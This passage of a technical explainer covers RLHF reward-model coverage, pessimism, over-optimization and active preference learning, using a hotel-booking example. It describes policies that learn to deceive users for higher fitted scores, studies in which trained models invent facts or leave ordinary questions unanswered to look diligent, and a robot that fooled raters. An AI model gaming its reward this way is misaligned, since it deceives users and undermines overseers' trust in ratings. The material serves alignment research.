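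Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for a change in prompts and one for a change in the policy's behaviour. The developer needs ratings on new requests if raters judged only city breaks and users then ask for group tours, but needs ratings of new tactics if the requests stay the same and the policy has found different ways to respond. The formula is difficult to apply in practice because its training error is defined relative to the true score, which comparisons do not normally reveal.

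Comparing frequencies is too strict in one respect. Nobody rated (5,0), so a policy that chooses it has an infinite ratio, even though the fitted score is right. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) therefore compares errors. Its coefficient is the smallest number C for which, whatever candidate policy the data might lead to, the average squared score error on the ideal policy's actions is at most C times the error on the rated actions. The resulting theorem bounds the learned policy's divergence from the ideal one by a constant times

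C × log(number of candidate policies) / number of comparisons

If coverage is ten times worse, the same guarantee can thus require ten times as many comparisons. The theorem assumes that raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and that the ideal policy is among the candidates. If savings beyond 4 units meant a worse hotel, the straight-line model would be wrong about (5,0), and this looser definition of coverage would not reveal the error.

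### Why covering one good policy can be enough

Early theory required data that covered every policy the algorithm might consider. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such data highly exploratory, and contrasts this requirement with the much weaker one that the data cover only the best policy.

The weaker requirement is enough if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the score of each action by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. In the booking example, the developer can add 0.1 to both diagonal entries of the matrix, a standard trick that keeps the uncertainty finite, and subtract the uncertainty from each fitted advantage over (3,0):

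| Booking | Fitted advantage over (3,0) | Uncertainty | Pessimistic advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0) | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2 |
| (5,1) | 2 | 3.26 | −1.26 | −2 |

The policy now takes the honest saving and rejects the deceptive one, even though the data contains no ratings of deception. The data only had to cover the good booking, because pessimism prevents the policy from choosing an unfamiliar booking on the basis of an overestimated score.

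Plain fitting lacks this protection. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a dataset in which raters compare one pair of actions many times and another pair only once. That single comparison favors the worse action more than a quarter of the time, and the policy that maximizes the fitted score may then choose a bad action. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times raters compare the first pair, while the pessimistic version's error shrinks to zero.

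Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the penalty for diverging from the reference policy also helps with coverage. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty never makes an action more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover the best penalised policy, and the developer can use the fitted scores without adjusting them.

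This guarantee requires more comparisons as the penalty weakens. At τ = 1 an action can become at most 2.7 times as likely, but at τ = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000 times, and the number of comparisons in the theorem grows even faster, with exp(2/τ). The guarantee is also relative to the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the best policy overall. In simulations by Wu and colleagues with six actions and τ = 1, plain scores did nearly as well as methods that give uncertain actions a bonus. Those simulations collected new comparisons as they ran, so they did not test the guarantee for fixed data.

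### How training undermines a good test result

Developers usually justify trust in a reward model with an argument like this:

1. The model predicts raters' choices on pairs outside its training data.
2. Those pairs resemble the actions that the policy will take.
3. Therefore the model ranks the policy's actions well.

A developer can check the first premise directly, with the accuracy and calibration tests described above. The second is roughly true at the start of policy training, when the policy is still the reference policy that produced the test pairs. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely, including those whose high scores are mistaken.

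Suppose the reference policy chooses the honest (3,0) almost always and the deceptive (5,1) once in 10,000 bookings. A test set of 1,000 pairs will probably contain no deceptive booking, so the model passes. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each action's probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The fitted scores are 3 and 5, so the odds of deception rise by a factor of exp(2/τ). The share of deceptive bookings is 0.07% at τ = 1, 23% at τ = 0.25, and 69% at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.2, the average fitted score has risen from 3.0 to 4.4, but the average true score has fallen from 3.0 to 1.6. The test result hasn't changed, because the test pairs still come from the reference policy.

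Even without a systematic gap like this one, a reward model that is unbiased across all actions tends to overrate the ones an optimizer picks. If 100 actions are equally good and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring action's score is about 2.5 too high on average.

The conclusion can still be true when the second premise fails. A model may extrapolate correctly, as the booking model does for (5,0). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case of a harmless error, the same constant added to every score. Depending on how the errors relate to what optimization favours, true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once (as in the booking example), or fall and then recover. A developer who has only the test result can't tell which of these will happen.

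### Over-optimization in experiments

Researchers call it over-optimization when further training on a score stops improving, or starts to reduce, the quality that the score stands for. Measuring it with people would require constant new ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled comparisons, a smaller proxy model learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized a policy against the proxy while recording both scores. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, along the curve

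gold score gain = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

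Replacing the reward model with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer, doesn't remove the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained with rubrics on medical questions. On a separate medical benchmark, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

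In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of one to two billion parameters against reward models of the same size, which gave the proxy score. They used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score did not appear in the gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

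A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour on particular questions. The prompts in the experiment rarely contained questions without an answer, and neither of the two reward models used in this part could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

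More data of the same kind helped. When the researchers picked the reply with the highest proxy score out of 64, the unbacked share of the gain was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000. These figures measure average quality on the usual kind of prompt, so the improvement may not extend to rare questions.

### Rating the policy's own actions

The most direct way to restore the second premise is to collect new ratings from the policy as it changes. In the booking example, 1 in 5,000 random pairs from the reference policy contains one deceptive and one honest booking. Once the policy deceives 69% of the time, 43% of its pairs do, and raters pick the honest booking in 88% of those. The next reward model then learns a strongly negative b. This method requires the policy to deceive first, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with real hotels.

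*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves how much fresh comparisons can help. Its coverage coefficient is the smallest C for which every combination of features varies at most C times as much under the ideal policy as in the data. With comparisons drawn only from the initial policy, the number needed to reach an error of ε grows as C/ε² in the worst case. With fresh comparisons in each round, it grows as the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the feature weights. For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 and about 3,900, though they leave out constants that may be large. Fresh comparisons help because each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so its next actions vary more in the features that matter and their ratings carry more information. This requires a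 large enough first batch, and when initial coverage is very poor, that batch may be too large to collect.

Three rounds of training on fresh comparisons raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and finally 45.4%. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%, so the run with fresh comparisons exceeded that result only from its second round. Because each later round also added new labels while the fixed-data run reused old ones, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of freshness from that of quantity. The labels came from a reward model, which can repeat the same mistake in every round.

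In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, but it limited how far the policy could move.

One variant checks only a sample of the policy's actions during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random 20% of actions and penalized the policy when the proxy score was much higher than the gold score. Judges then preferred the trained policy to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 67% without checks. Checking 2% of actions with a penalty ten times as large produced almost no improvement. At 512 actions per step for 600 steps, checking 20% of actions requires about 61,000 checks, which would cost at least $61,000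 if people made them.

### Staying close to familiar actions

Penalising divergence is far cheaper than collecting ratings, but it may only limit how far a policy diverges, without making any given divergence safer. That would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing collapse. The gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak under a loose penalty, in one exploratory run, and at most 0.007 under tighter ones.

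The summarization experiments in *Beyond RLHF* support the same conclusion. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization reached a divergence of 64, and its summaries beat human-written ones 47% of the time. A closely related method with an explicit penalty reduced the divergence to 31, but its win rate was 49%, an increase within the noise. Standard RLHF had a divergence of 25 and a win rate of 72%.

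Coverage can also be poor when the divergence is small. Suppose a policy takes some action 1% of the time that the reference policy takes once in a million. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.08 because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Tang and colleagues' coefficient is 10 because it squares the ratio. A penalty on the divergence can therefore allow rare actions that the ratings contain almost no information about.

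How far a policy should move depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an upper limit on the true gain. The limit grows as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more divergence. They tested how the gain depends on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. When labels were free of noise, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, far better than growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. With the smallest proxy, it fitted about as well as plain logarithmic growth, so the exact shape is less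 certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The theory assumes that the quality of each action is independent of the others, which leaves out the generalization across features that made (5,0) predictable.

### The price of pessimism

Nobody can compute the uncertainty exactly for large models, so developers approximate it. One method is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommended. This fails when the models share a mistake. Wang and colleagues used two reward models built on different language models and rewarded a policy with the lower of the two scores. Judges preferred the result to the starting policy 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a single reward model. Replies also grew to 728 tokens on average.

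Even exact pessimism penalises unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad. Suppose a booking saves 3 units and includes free breakfast, which users value at 2 units but which no rated booking included. Its fitted advantage over (3,0) is 0 and its uncertainty is 3.16, so the pessimistic policy rejects it, as it does the deceptive booking. The policy treats the two as equally risky until someone rates a booking with breakfast and a booking with a lie.

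## Choosing the actions that people are asked to rate

People have limited time to rate bookings, so the booking developer has to choose which ones to show them. Active learning means choosing questions by how informative their answers are likely to be.

A question is informative when the objectives that still fit the data predict different answers to it. Suppose the developer thinks two objectives equally likely: m, on which users don't mind deception, and m − 4d, on which they do. Both predict that 73% of raters will choose (3,0) over (2,0), so the answer can't help to decide between them. For the deceptive (5,1) against the honest (3,0), one objective predicts 88% and the other 12%. A single answer then shifts the odds between the two objectives from even to about 7 to 1. Information gain puts a number on this:

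information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each objective's own prediction

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for a toss-up. For the deceptive pair, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each objective's own prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.47 bits. Two honest bookings that save the same amount also have an average prediction of 50%, but each objective's own prediction is also 50%, so the gain is zero.

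The developer ultimately cares about the value of information, which is how much the answer to a question would improve the policy's performance on average. Before the rater answers, the deceptive booking has an expected score of 3 (the average of 5 and 1), the same as the honest one. If the rater picks the deceptive booking, its expected score rises to about 4.5. If the rater picks the honest one, the assistant makes that booking and scores 3. The average of the two outcomes is 3.76, so the question is worth 0.76 units of savings. Nobody can do this calculation for a realistic system, because it requires working out the best policy after every possible answer and averaging over everything that might then happen. Researchers instead use acquisition functions, which are simpler formulas that estimate how useful a question will be.

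### Inventing actions to ask about

A developer who only picks from recorded bookings can't ask people to rate a lie if none of those bookings contains one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed inventing the missing actions, illustrating this with the trolley problem. A train conductor can stay on the current track or divert to another. A consequentialist wants to harm as few people as possible, while a deontologist refuses to steer the train into anyone. These views conflict only when the current track has more people on it than the other and the other isn't empty. That case may never come up in ordinary operation, so a learner that waits for it may never find out which view its user holds.

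Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), constructs such cases and asks about them:

1. The system acts in its training environment without any rater involved. A generative model learns from the record what situations occur and what each step leads to. It can then produce new sequences of steps and estimate how likely any sequence is.
2. An ensemble of four neural networks learns from the labels collected so far, starting with a few labelled demonstrations. Each network classifies a step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each class has a fixed reward (in one task 1, 0 and −10). The networks train on the same labels but start from different random weights.
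3. An optimizer searches for sequences that would make useful questions.
4. The rater labels every step of those sequences, the networks retrain, and the process returns to the search. It stops when the rater is satisfied with what the networks score highest and lowest, and finds the cases they are unsure about hard to judge too.
5. The policy plans ahead with the generative model and takes the steps with the highest predicted reward.

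The search in step 3 looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the generative model, and the constant λ sets how much realism counts. At λ = 0 the optimizer can propose sequences that could never happen, while a large λ keeps it close to ordinary behaviour. ReQueST runs the search once for each of four versions of J:

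- **Most uncertain.** J is the disagreement within the ensemble, measured as the average divergence of each network's prediction from the ensemble's mean prediction. Mathematically this is the information gain defined above, with the four networks as the candidate objectives.
- **Highest predicted reward.** This search finds behaviour that the networks overrate while it is still hypothetical, before a policy can exploit it.
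- **Lowest predicted reward.** Unsafe behaviour is rare in ordinary data, and this search supplies examples of it.
- **Most novel.** J is the distance from everything the rater has already labelled. This helps early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is a poor guide.

### Results with simulated raters

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains, with three random seeds each. A program that knew the true reward replaced the human rater. In the main baselines, this program rated only behaviour that the system produced in its training environment, either by pursuing the current predicted reward or by acting at random.

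| Domain | Change between training and test | Best setting for realism | Query type whose removal hurt most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Digits 5–9 in training, 0–4 in test | Intermediate λ | Most uncertain |
| Navigating a square map | Start in the opposite corner, near a trap | λ = 0 | Most uncertain |
| Car Racing, a video game | None | Only sequences the generative model considers feasible | Lowest predicted reward |

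In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of unsafe states, and its policy never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised none, and their policies failed 75% of the time. The system hardly ever reached the trap from its training corner, so the baselines had no opportunity to request ratings of it.

But the researchers had designed this task as a sanity check in which unrealistic queries were expected to do better. They wrote the rules of movement into the generative model by hand and let each query place the system anywhere on the map. In a further comparison, a baseline that used positions drawn at random from the whole map also learned, but more slowly. Much of ReQueST's advantage in navigation therefore came from being able to include the trap in its queries at all, and less from how it selected them.

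The digit task has a similar limitation. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers had trained the generative model on all ten digits, so the optimizer could produce the missing ones and get labels for them. The result shows that labels on missing cases help, but not that the method can find cases missing from the generative model's own data. For example, a generator trained only on honest bookings may be unable to produce one that includes a lie.

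Invented questions also have a drawback when nothing changes after training. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation systems in their training environments, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse, because labels on real behaviour were then more useful. In Car Racing, which also had no change between training and test, ReQueST still did better than the baselines, mostly because their questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

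### Can people judge invented actions?

Human raters, unlike simulated ones, may be confused by what they are asked to rate. In Car Racing, the optimizer at first produced incomprehensible sequences even at high values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start every sequence from a real situation and restrict how the search could alter what followed.

In the booking example, if a strange question leads raters to answer at random half the time, the predictions of 88% and 12% become 69% and 31%, and the information gain falls from 0.47 bits to 0.11. That is a loss of over three-quarters, but the question is still more useful than a perfectly clear one about two honest bookings, which provides no information. Collecting more answers can compensate for random ones. Consistent misreading is worse, because extra answers only make the learner more confident in the mistake.

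Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with human raters. The system had to eat three apples in a three-dimensional arena. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the system stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the system could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a generative model could learn to produce realistic video of it. One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 clips of random behaviour, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. In a second round, one contractor spent two hours judging clips found by searching for the highest and lowest predicted reward.

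The resulting system ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard algorithm learned to eat all three, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in its best case. All of ReQueST's falls in training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring.

People's judgements of invented clips were thus good enough to train on, at least in a world where dangers such as cliffs are easy to see. Making the clips realistic took 160 of the 170 hours. The experiment provides less evidence about how to choose which clips to ask about, because its baselines did not include a version without the optimized clips. It does show that random clips can contain few examples of important behavior. Only about 10 of the first 500 showed the system eating an apple, and when the researchers replaced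 the curves with simple labels of good, neutral or unsafe, the system barely managed to eat one apple per episode.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the method assumes people can recognise an unsafe state. The robot that held its gripper in front of the camera fooled raters in real clips, and it would have fooled them in invented clips too.

### Picking from a pool of existing actions

For language models, developers usually generate many replies and choose which pairs to send to raters. Recent work has tried to choose more useful pairs and to do so more efficiently.

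Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble requires training several models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead uses a single network and tracks how uncertain its weights are along 200 directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter (a standard tool for updating an estimate as measurements arrive) revises that uncertainty without revisiting earlier answers. The developer can then draw 100 plausible reward models and compute the information gain of each possible question. In tests on 12 simulated robot and maze tasks, with 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 and computer-generated answers, the method ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and predicted preferences better.

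Choosing the questions contributed little to the new method's success. On a measure of how quickly predictions improved, choosing questions by information gain beat asking random ones by 0.12 for the ensemble but by only 0.01 for the new method, which is within the noise. With chosen questions, the new method was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble, so it would still have been ahead with random ones. Its advantage came from learning more from each answer. On labels from crowdworkers, none of the five methods tested predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers, since their method assumes a single rater.

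Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many methods target the wrong uncertainty. Suppose the developer estimates that one booking beats another by 3 ± 2, and that a third beats a fourth by 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range, from 1 to 5, favours the same booking. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the better booking is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun's rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

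width of the uncertainty − size of the estimated difference

This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the developer asks about the second. In an idealised problem with d unrelated questions, one of them a near-tie with a difference of ε, they prove that the number of labels this rule needs grows as d + 1/ε². For a rule that always asks the question with the widest uncertainty, the number grows as d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 200 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

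They also tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training only the final layer of a reward model. Over 50 runs, the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than five alternatives, including random selection. The rule also did better when the reward models picked the best of eight replies, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

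The rule suits its goal of getting the preferred side of every pair right, but that goal differs from the value of information. If users value two bookings at 3.0 and 3.1, it takes a great many ratings to determine which they prefer, and a mistake loses the user only 0.1 in value. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) selects comparisons that are closer to what the policy will do. It compares the best candidate so far with either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain.

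In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that choosing which pairs of replies to label gave no consistent improvement in win rate over labelling random pairs, and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. They trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimization, using fresh replies from the model in training. Their selection method chose the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in the score implied by the policy. Other language models and reward models judged the replies.

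Choosing the pairs did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with one of the judges. Accuracy held steady with chosen pairs.

This result doesn't refute Zhao and Jun, because the two selection rules are nearly opposite. Oh and colleagues selected pairs that the model already rated very differently, while Zhao and Jun look for pairs that are still in doubt. But the result does mean that selection methods need to be shown to beat random choice, which takes no extra work. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the model's own replies already contain enough variety. That may be true for average quality on ordinary prompts, but it can't be true for an action that occurs once in 10,000 replies, because neither random choice nor a selection rule will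 find it in a pool of a few hundred.

### Mistakes that every model shares

Selection by uncertainty misses any mistake that all the models share, as does pessimism based on an ensemble. Suppose the booking developer trains five reward models on honest bookings and starts each with b = 0. All five ignore deception and score (5,1) at 5. Because they agree, the information gain of asking about (5,1) is zero. If the models had started from different random values of b, they would have disagreed, and the developer would have asked about (5,1). When no rated pair varies a feature, the ensemble's disagreement about that feature reflects only the models' starting values and incidental effects of training.

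This objection is right about selection by uncertainty alone, but ReQueST's other searches answer part of it. A search for the highest predicted reward would find (5,1) immediately, however confident the models were. Something similar happened in the navigation task. The demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was better still. The first searches for high reward landed in the far corner of the map, and the simulated rater's label of "neutral" corrected the error. The predicted reward is an average over the ensemble, so it can be very high only if most members share the mistake.

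That episode shows how the correction works, but not that this search was necessary. When Reddy and colleagues removed it from the navigation task and kept the other three, performance did not get worse.

Searches for extreme rewards also miss some shared mistakes. The booking with free breakfast has a fitted score of 3, which is neither the highest nor the lowest, so probably only a search for novelty would find it. Novelty depends on how the system represents actions. ReQueST measures distance between compressed descriptions of situations, and if the compression drops a detail, two situations that differ only in that detail look the same. In the digit task, the "novel" queries were often grainy versions of digits that the rater had already labelled. They helped at first, but later in training the system learned faster without them.

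### Offering answers that differ from each other

Another way around the blind spot is to make the candidate answers differ regardless of the reward model's current estimates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the language model produces only secular replies, raters can't express this difference in what they want, and no rule for choosing among those replies will reveal it.

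To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four replies to each. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against survival, meaning economic and physical security. Two replies took opposite sides, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default reply. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

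Drawing several replies from the same model didn't solve the problem. Only 15% of sets of four included a reply with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. The researchers then asked a model to write all four replies together and to make them "represent diverse values", without saying which ones. This raised the shares to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes similar ones less likely.

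The variety also made values easier to learn. The researchers took prompts from the PRISM dataset and had GPT-4o choose the reply that best expressed a given value. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn replies expressed that value hardly more often than the original model, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on diverse replies from a single model were judged to express it better than the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 86% of the time for one contrast and 78% for the other. The test therefore shows that a consistent preference can be learned from diverse replies, but not how well the same training would capture the less consistent preferences of real people.

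Zhang and colleagues later collected such preferences in a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people from the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately different replies and one default reply. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can study how people disagree about replies to the same prompt.

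These findings also qualify the suggestion that a model's own replies vary enough. The replies may vary enough to improve an average win rate but still leave out views that many people hold. Asking a model for diverse replies can only add differences that the model itself generates. *CommunityBench* (2026) instead draws its options from Reddit comments. It rejects any comment too similar to one already chosen and takes comments from different levels of popularity and emotional tone.

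### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also choose the rater. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing the most reliable one can be a mistake. The paper describes each rater by a sensitivity, as in the extended Bradley-Terry model. A rater with very high sensitivity always picks the better of two actions, which reveals which action is better but not by how much. A less sensitive rater sometimes picks the worse action, and does so more often when the two are close in value.

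Suppose the developer knows that one booking is better than another and wants to know whether the gap is 1 or 3. A rater with sensitivity 4 picks the better booking 98% of the time if the gap is 1 and almost 100% if it is 3. A rater with sensitivity 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if it is 3. One answer from the less sensitive rater therefore gives nearly four times as much information about the gap.

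Barnett and colleagues' method calculates how accurate the learner's estimate would be, on average, after each rater's answer, and asks the rater whose answer would make it most accurate. They simulated 21 raters with sensitivities from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether the menu suited vegans. Over 100 questions, the method learned the weights on these features more accurately than always asking the most sensitive rater or picking one at random. It tended to start with sensitive raters, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, and then move to less sensitive ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

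In the simulation, the method had every rater's exact sensitivity, and all the raters had the same taste in restaurants. With real people, the developer would have to estimate the sensitivities from the answers, and someone who likes spicier food than everyone else could look like a careless rater.

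## What disagreement between raters consists of

A rater with unusual tastes can give the same answers as a careless one, and the same ambiguity affects the votes of a whole group. Suppose a user has to cancel a non-refundable hotel room and asks an assistant how to get the money back. Reply A offers a ready-made message telling the hotel that the user has fallen ill. Reply B sympathises and suggests asking the hotel for a favour. A developer asks 100 raters which reply is more helpful, and 60 choose A. At least five situations would produce that result:

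- Slips: everyone prefers A, but raters click without reading 80% of the time. The 20 attentive answers go to A, and the other 80 divide evenly.
- Different readings: 60 raters take "helpful" to mean practical, and 40 take it to mean comforting. All of them would agree that A is more practical and B more comforting.
- Missing context: nobody has told the raters whether the user really is ill. They would all choose A if so and B if not, and 60 of them assume that the user is ill.
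- Different values: everyone assumes that the user is well. Sixty raters see no harm in a small lie to a hotel, and 40 think an assistant should never suggest one.
- No settled view: the raters have never thought about such cases. Each of them answers according to whether the money or the lie comes to mind first, and picks A 60% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model gives A a score 0.41 higher than B in all five cases. Asking the same raters again separates some of them. With slips or no settled view, each answer has a 60% chance of being A, so a rater gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In the other three cases, raters repeat their answers as long as they read the question the same way and assume the same facts. Further tests can narrow down the cause:

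| Source of the split | Same answer twice | Further test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 52% | Give raters more time | Average more answers or simplify the task |
| No settled view | 52% | Change the wording or the order | Let raters say they are unsure, or drop the question |
| Different readings | 100% | Ask about practicality and comfort separately | Rewrite the question |
| Missing context | 100% | Say whether the user is ill | Add the fact to the prompt |
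| Different values | 100% | Make all of these changes and see if the split remains | Represent both views in the objective, or decide openly which one counts |

Averaging more answers helps when raters disagree because of slips, since it confirms that they prefer A. If they disagree because they lack context, averaging teaches the system to suggest the illness message to people who are well.

### Who rated what in PRISM and PluriHarms

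Two public datasets record enough about individual raters to study these questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to make some personal or controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. In later turns, people rated two replies from the model they had liked best.

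Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, which leaves room for raters to interpret "good" differently. They also acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores, since it demands more thought than a choice between two replies. The values people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

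The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts. The raters imagined that an AI assistant had answered each prompt helpfully and accurately, and scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A language model had written eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers chose the prompts mostly from the middle of this range to get cases on which people would disagree.

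Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in the harm ratings. Traits of the raters, such as age, politics and empathy, explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to see less harm.

Some of the disagreement nevertheless comes from stable differences between raters. Given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 20 points, compared with 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. However, the model may have learned little more than how high each person tends to rate.

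### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that many ratings do not express preferences at all. They sort ratings into four categories:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to answer anyway.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may change with the wording or the context.
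- A measurement artefact is the result of a fault in the measuring, such as a confusing question or an inattentive rater.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, even if the rater has not fully worked them out.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Psychologists have also studied constructed preferences for decades. For example, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die.

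Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, to ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and to fix the task or screen the raters where artefacts appear. Developers would then apply methods for representing diverse values only to genuine preferences. The scheme has no separate category for missing context, so a rater who imagines a different situation each time would probably look like someone with a constructed preference.

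Their argument has six steps:

1. Developers treat each rating as a measurement of a preference that the rater holds.
2. Someone who holds a preference gives much the same answer when asked again, or when asked in different words with the same meaning.
3. Raters often fail this test, especially on questions about values.
4. Many ratings therefore do not measure settled preferences.
5. The resulting errors lean in one direction, so averaging does not remove them.
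6. Developers should therefore check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

Steps 3 and 5 are empirical claims, which the researchers tested on PRISM and PluriHarms.

### How often raters contradict themselves

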